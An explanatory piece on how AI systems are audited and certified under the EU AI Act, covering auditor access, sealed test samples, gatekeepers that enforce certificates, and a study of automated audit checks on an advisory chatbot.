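Under the AI Act, most developers may assess their own systems, but independent certification bodies must check some systems. National authorities monitor compliance once a system is on the market. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But an authority can't easily show that a system's accuracy was not "appropriate" if the developer chose the measure, the test data and the pass mark.

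The access an auditor needs depends on what it wants to measure. It only needs to use the system to find a failure rate on its own test cases. RoMA also requires confidence scores for wrong answers, which a commercial service may not reveal. An auditor testing a sealed sample of real use needs the company's logs and enough information to establish the right answers. Those records may contain medical or financial details, so the auditor would need legal authority to see them and a duty to protect them. The auditor also needs a record of every change to the system to know whether a certificate is still valid.

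Wang proved that access to a model's internal workings does not generally remove the need to test it on fresh cases with known answers.

deVadoss would divide the work. The regulator would set the firm's allowance for false certificates and name the groups that need separate guarantees, and an independent body would draw the sealed sample and check it. Cloud providers, app stores, payment companies and insurers could refuse to deal with a company that had no valid certificate. Some of them can also see how customers really use a system, which would help expose a false declaration. But cloud providers that sell AI themselves would be policing their competitors, and deVadoss leaves open who would oversee these gatekeepers.

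Software can do some of the routine work of an audit. Paul and Nandy tried 43 automated checks on the advisory chatbot and found the same eight problems as a manual audit, in 18 hours instead of 72. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures the software flagged. Paul and Nandy tested only two systems, and the checks cover only what their designers thought to include.
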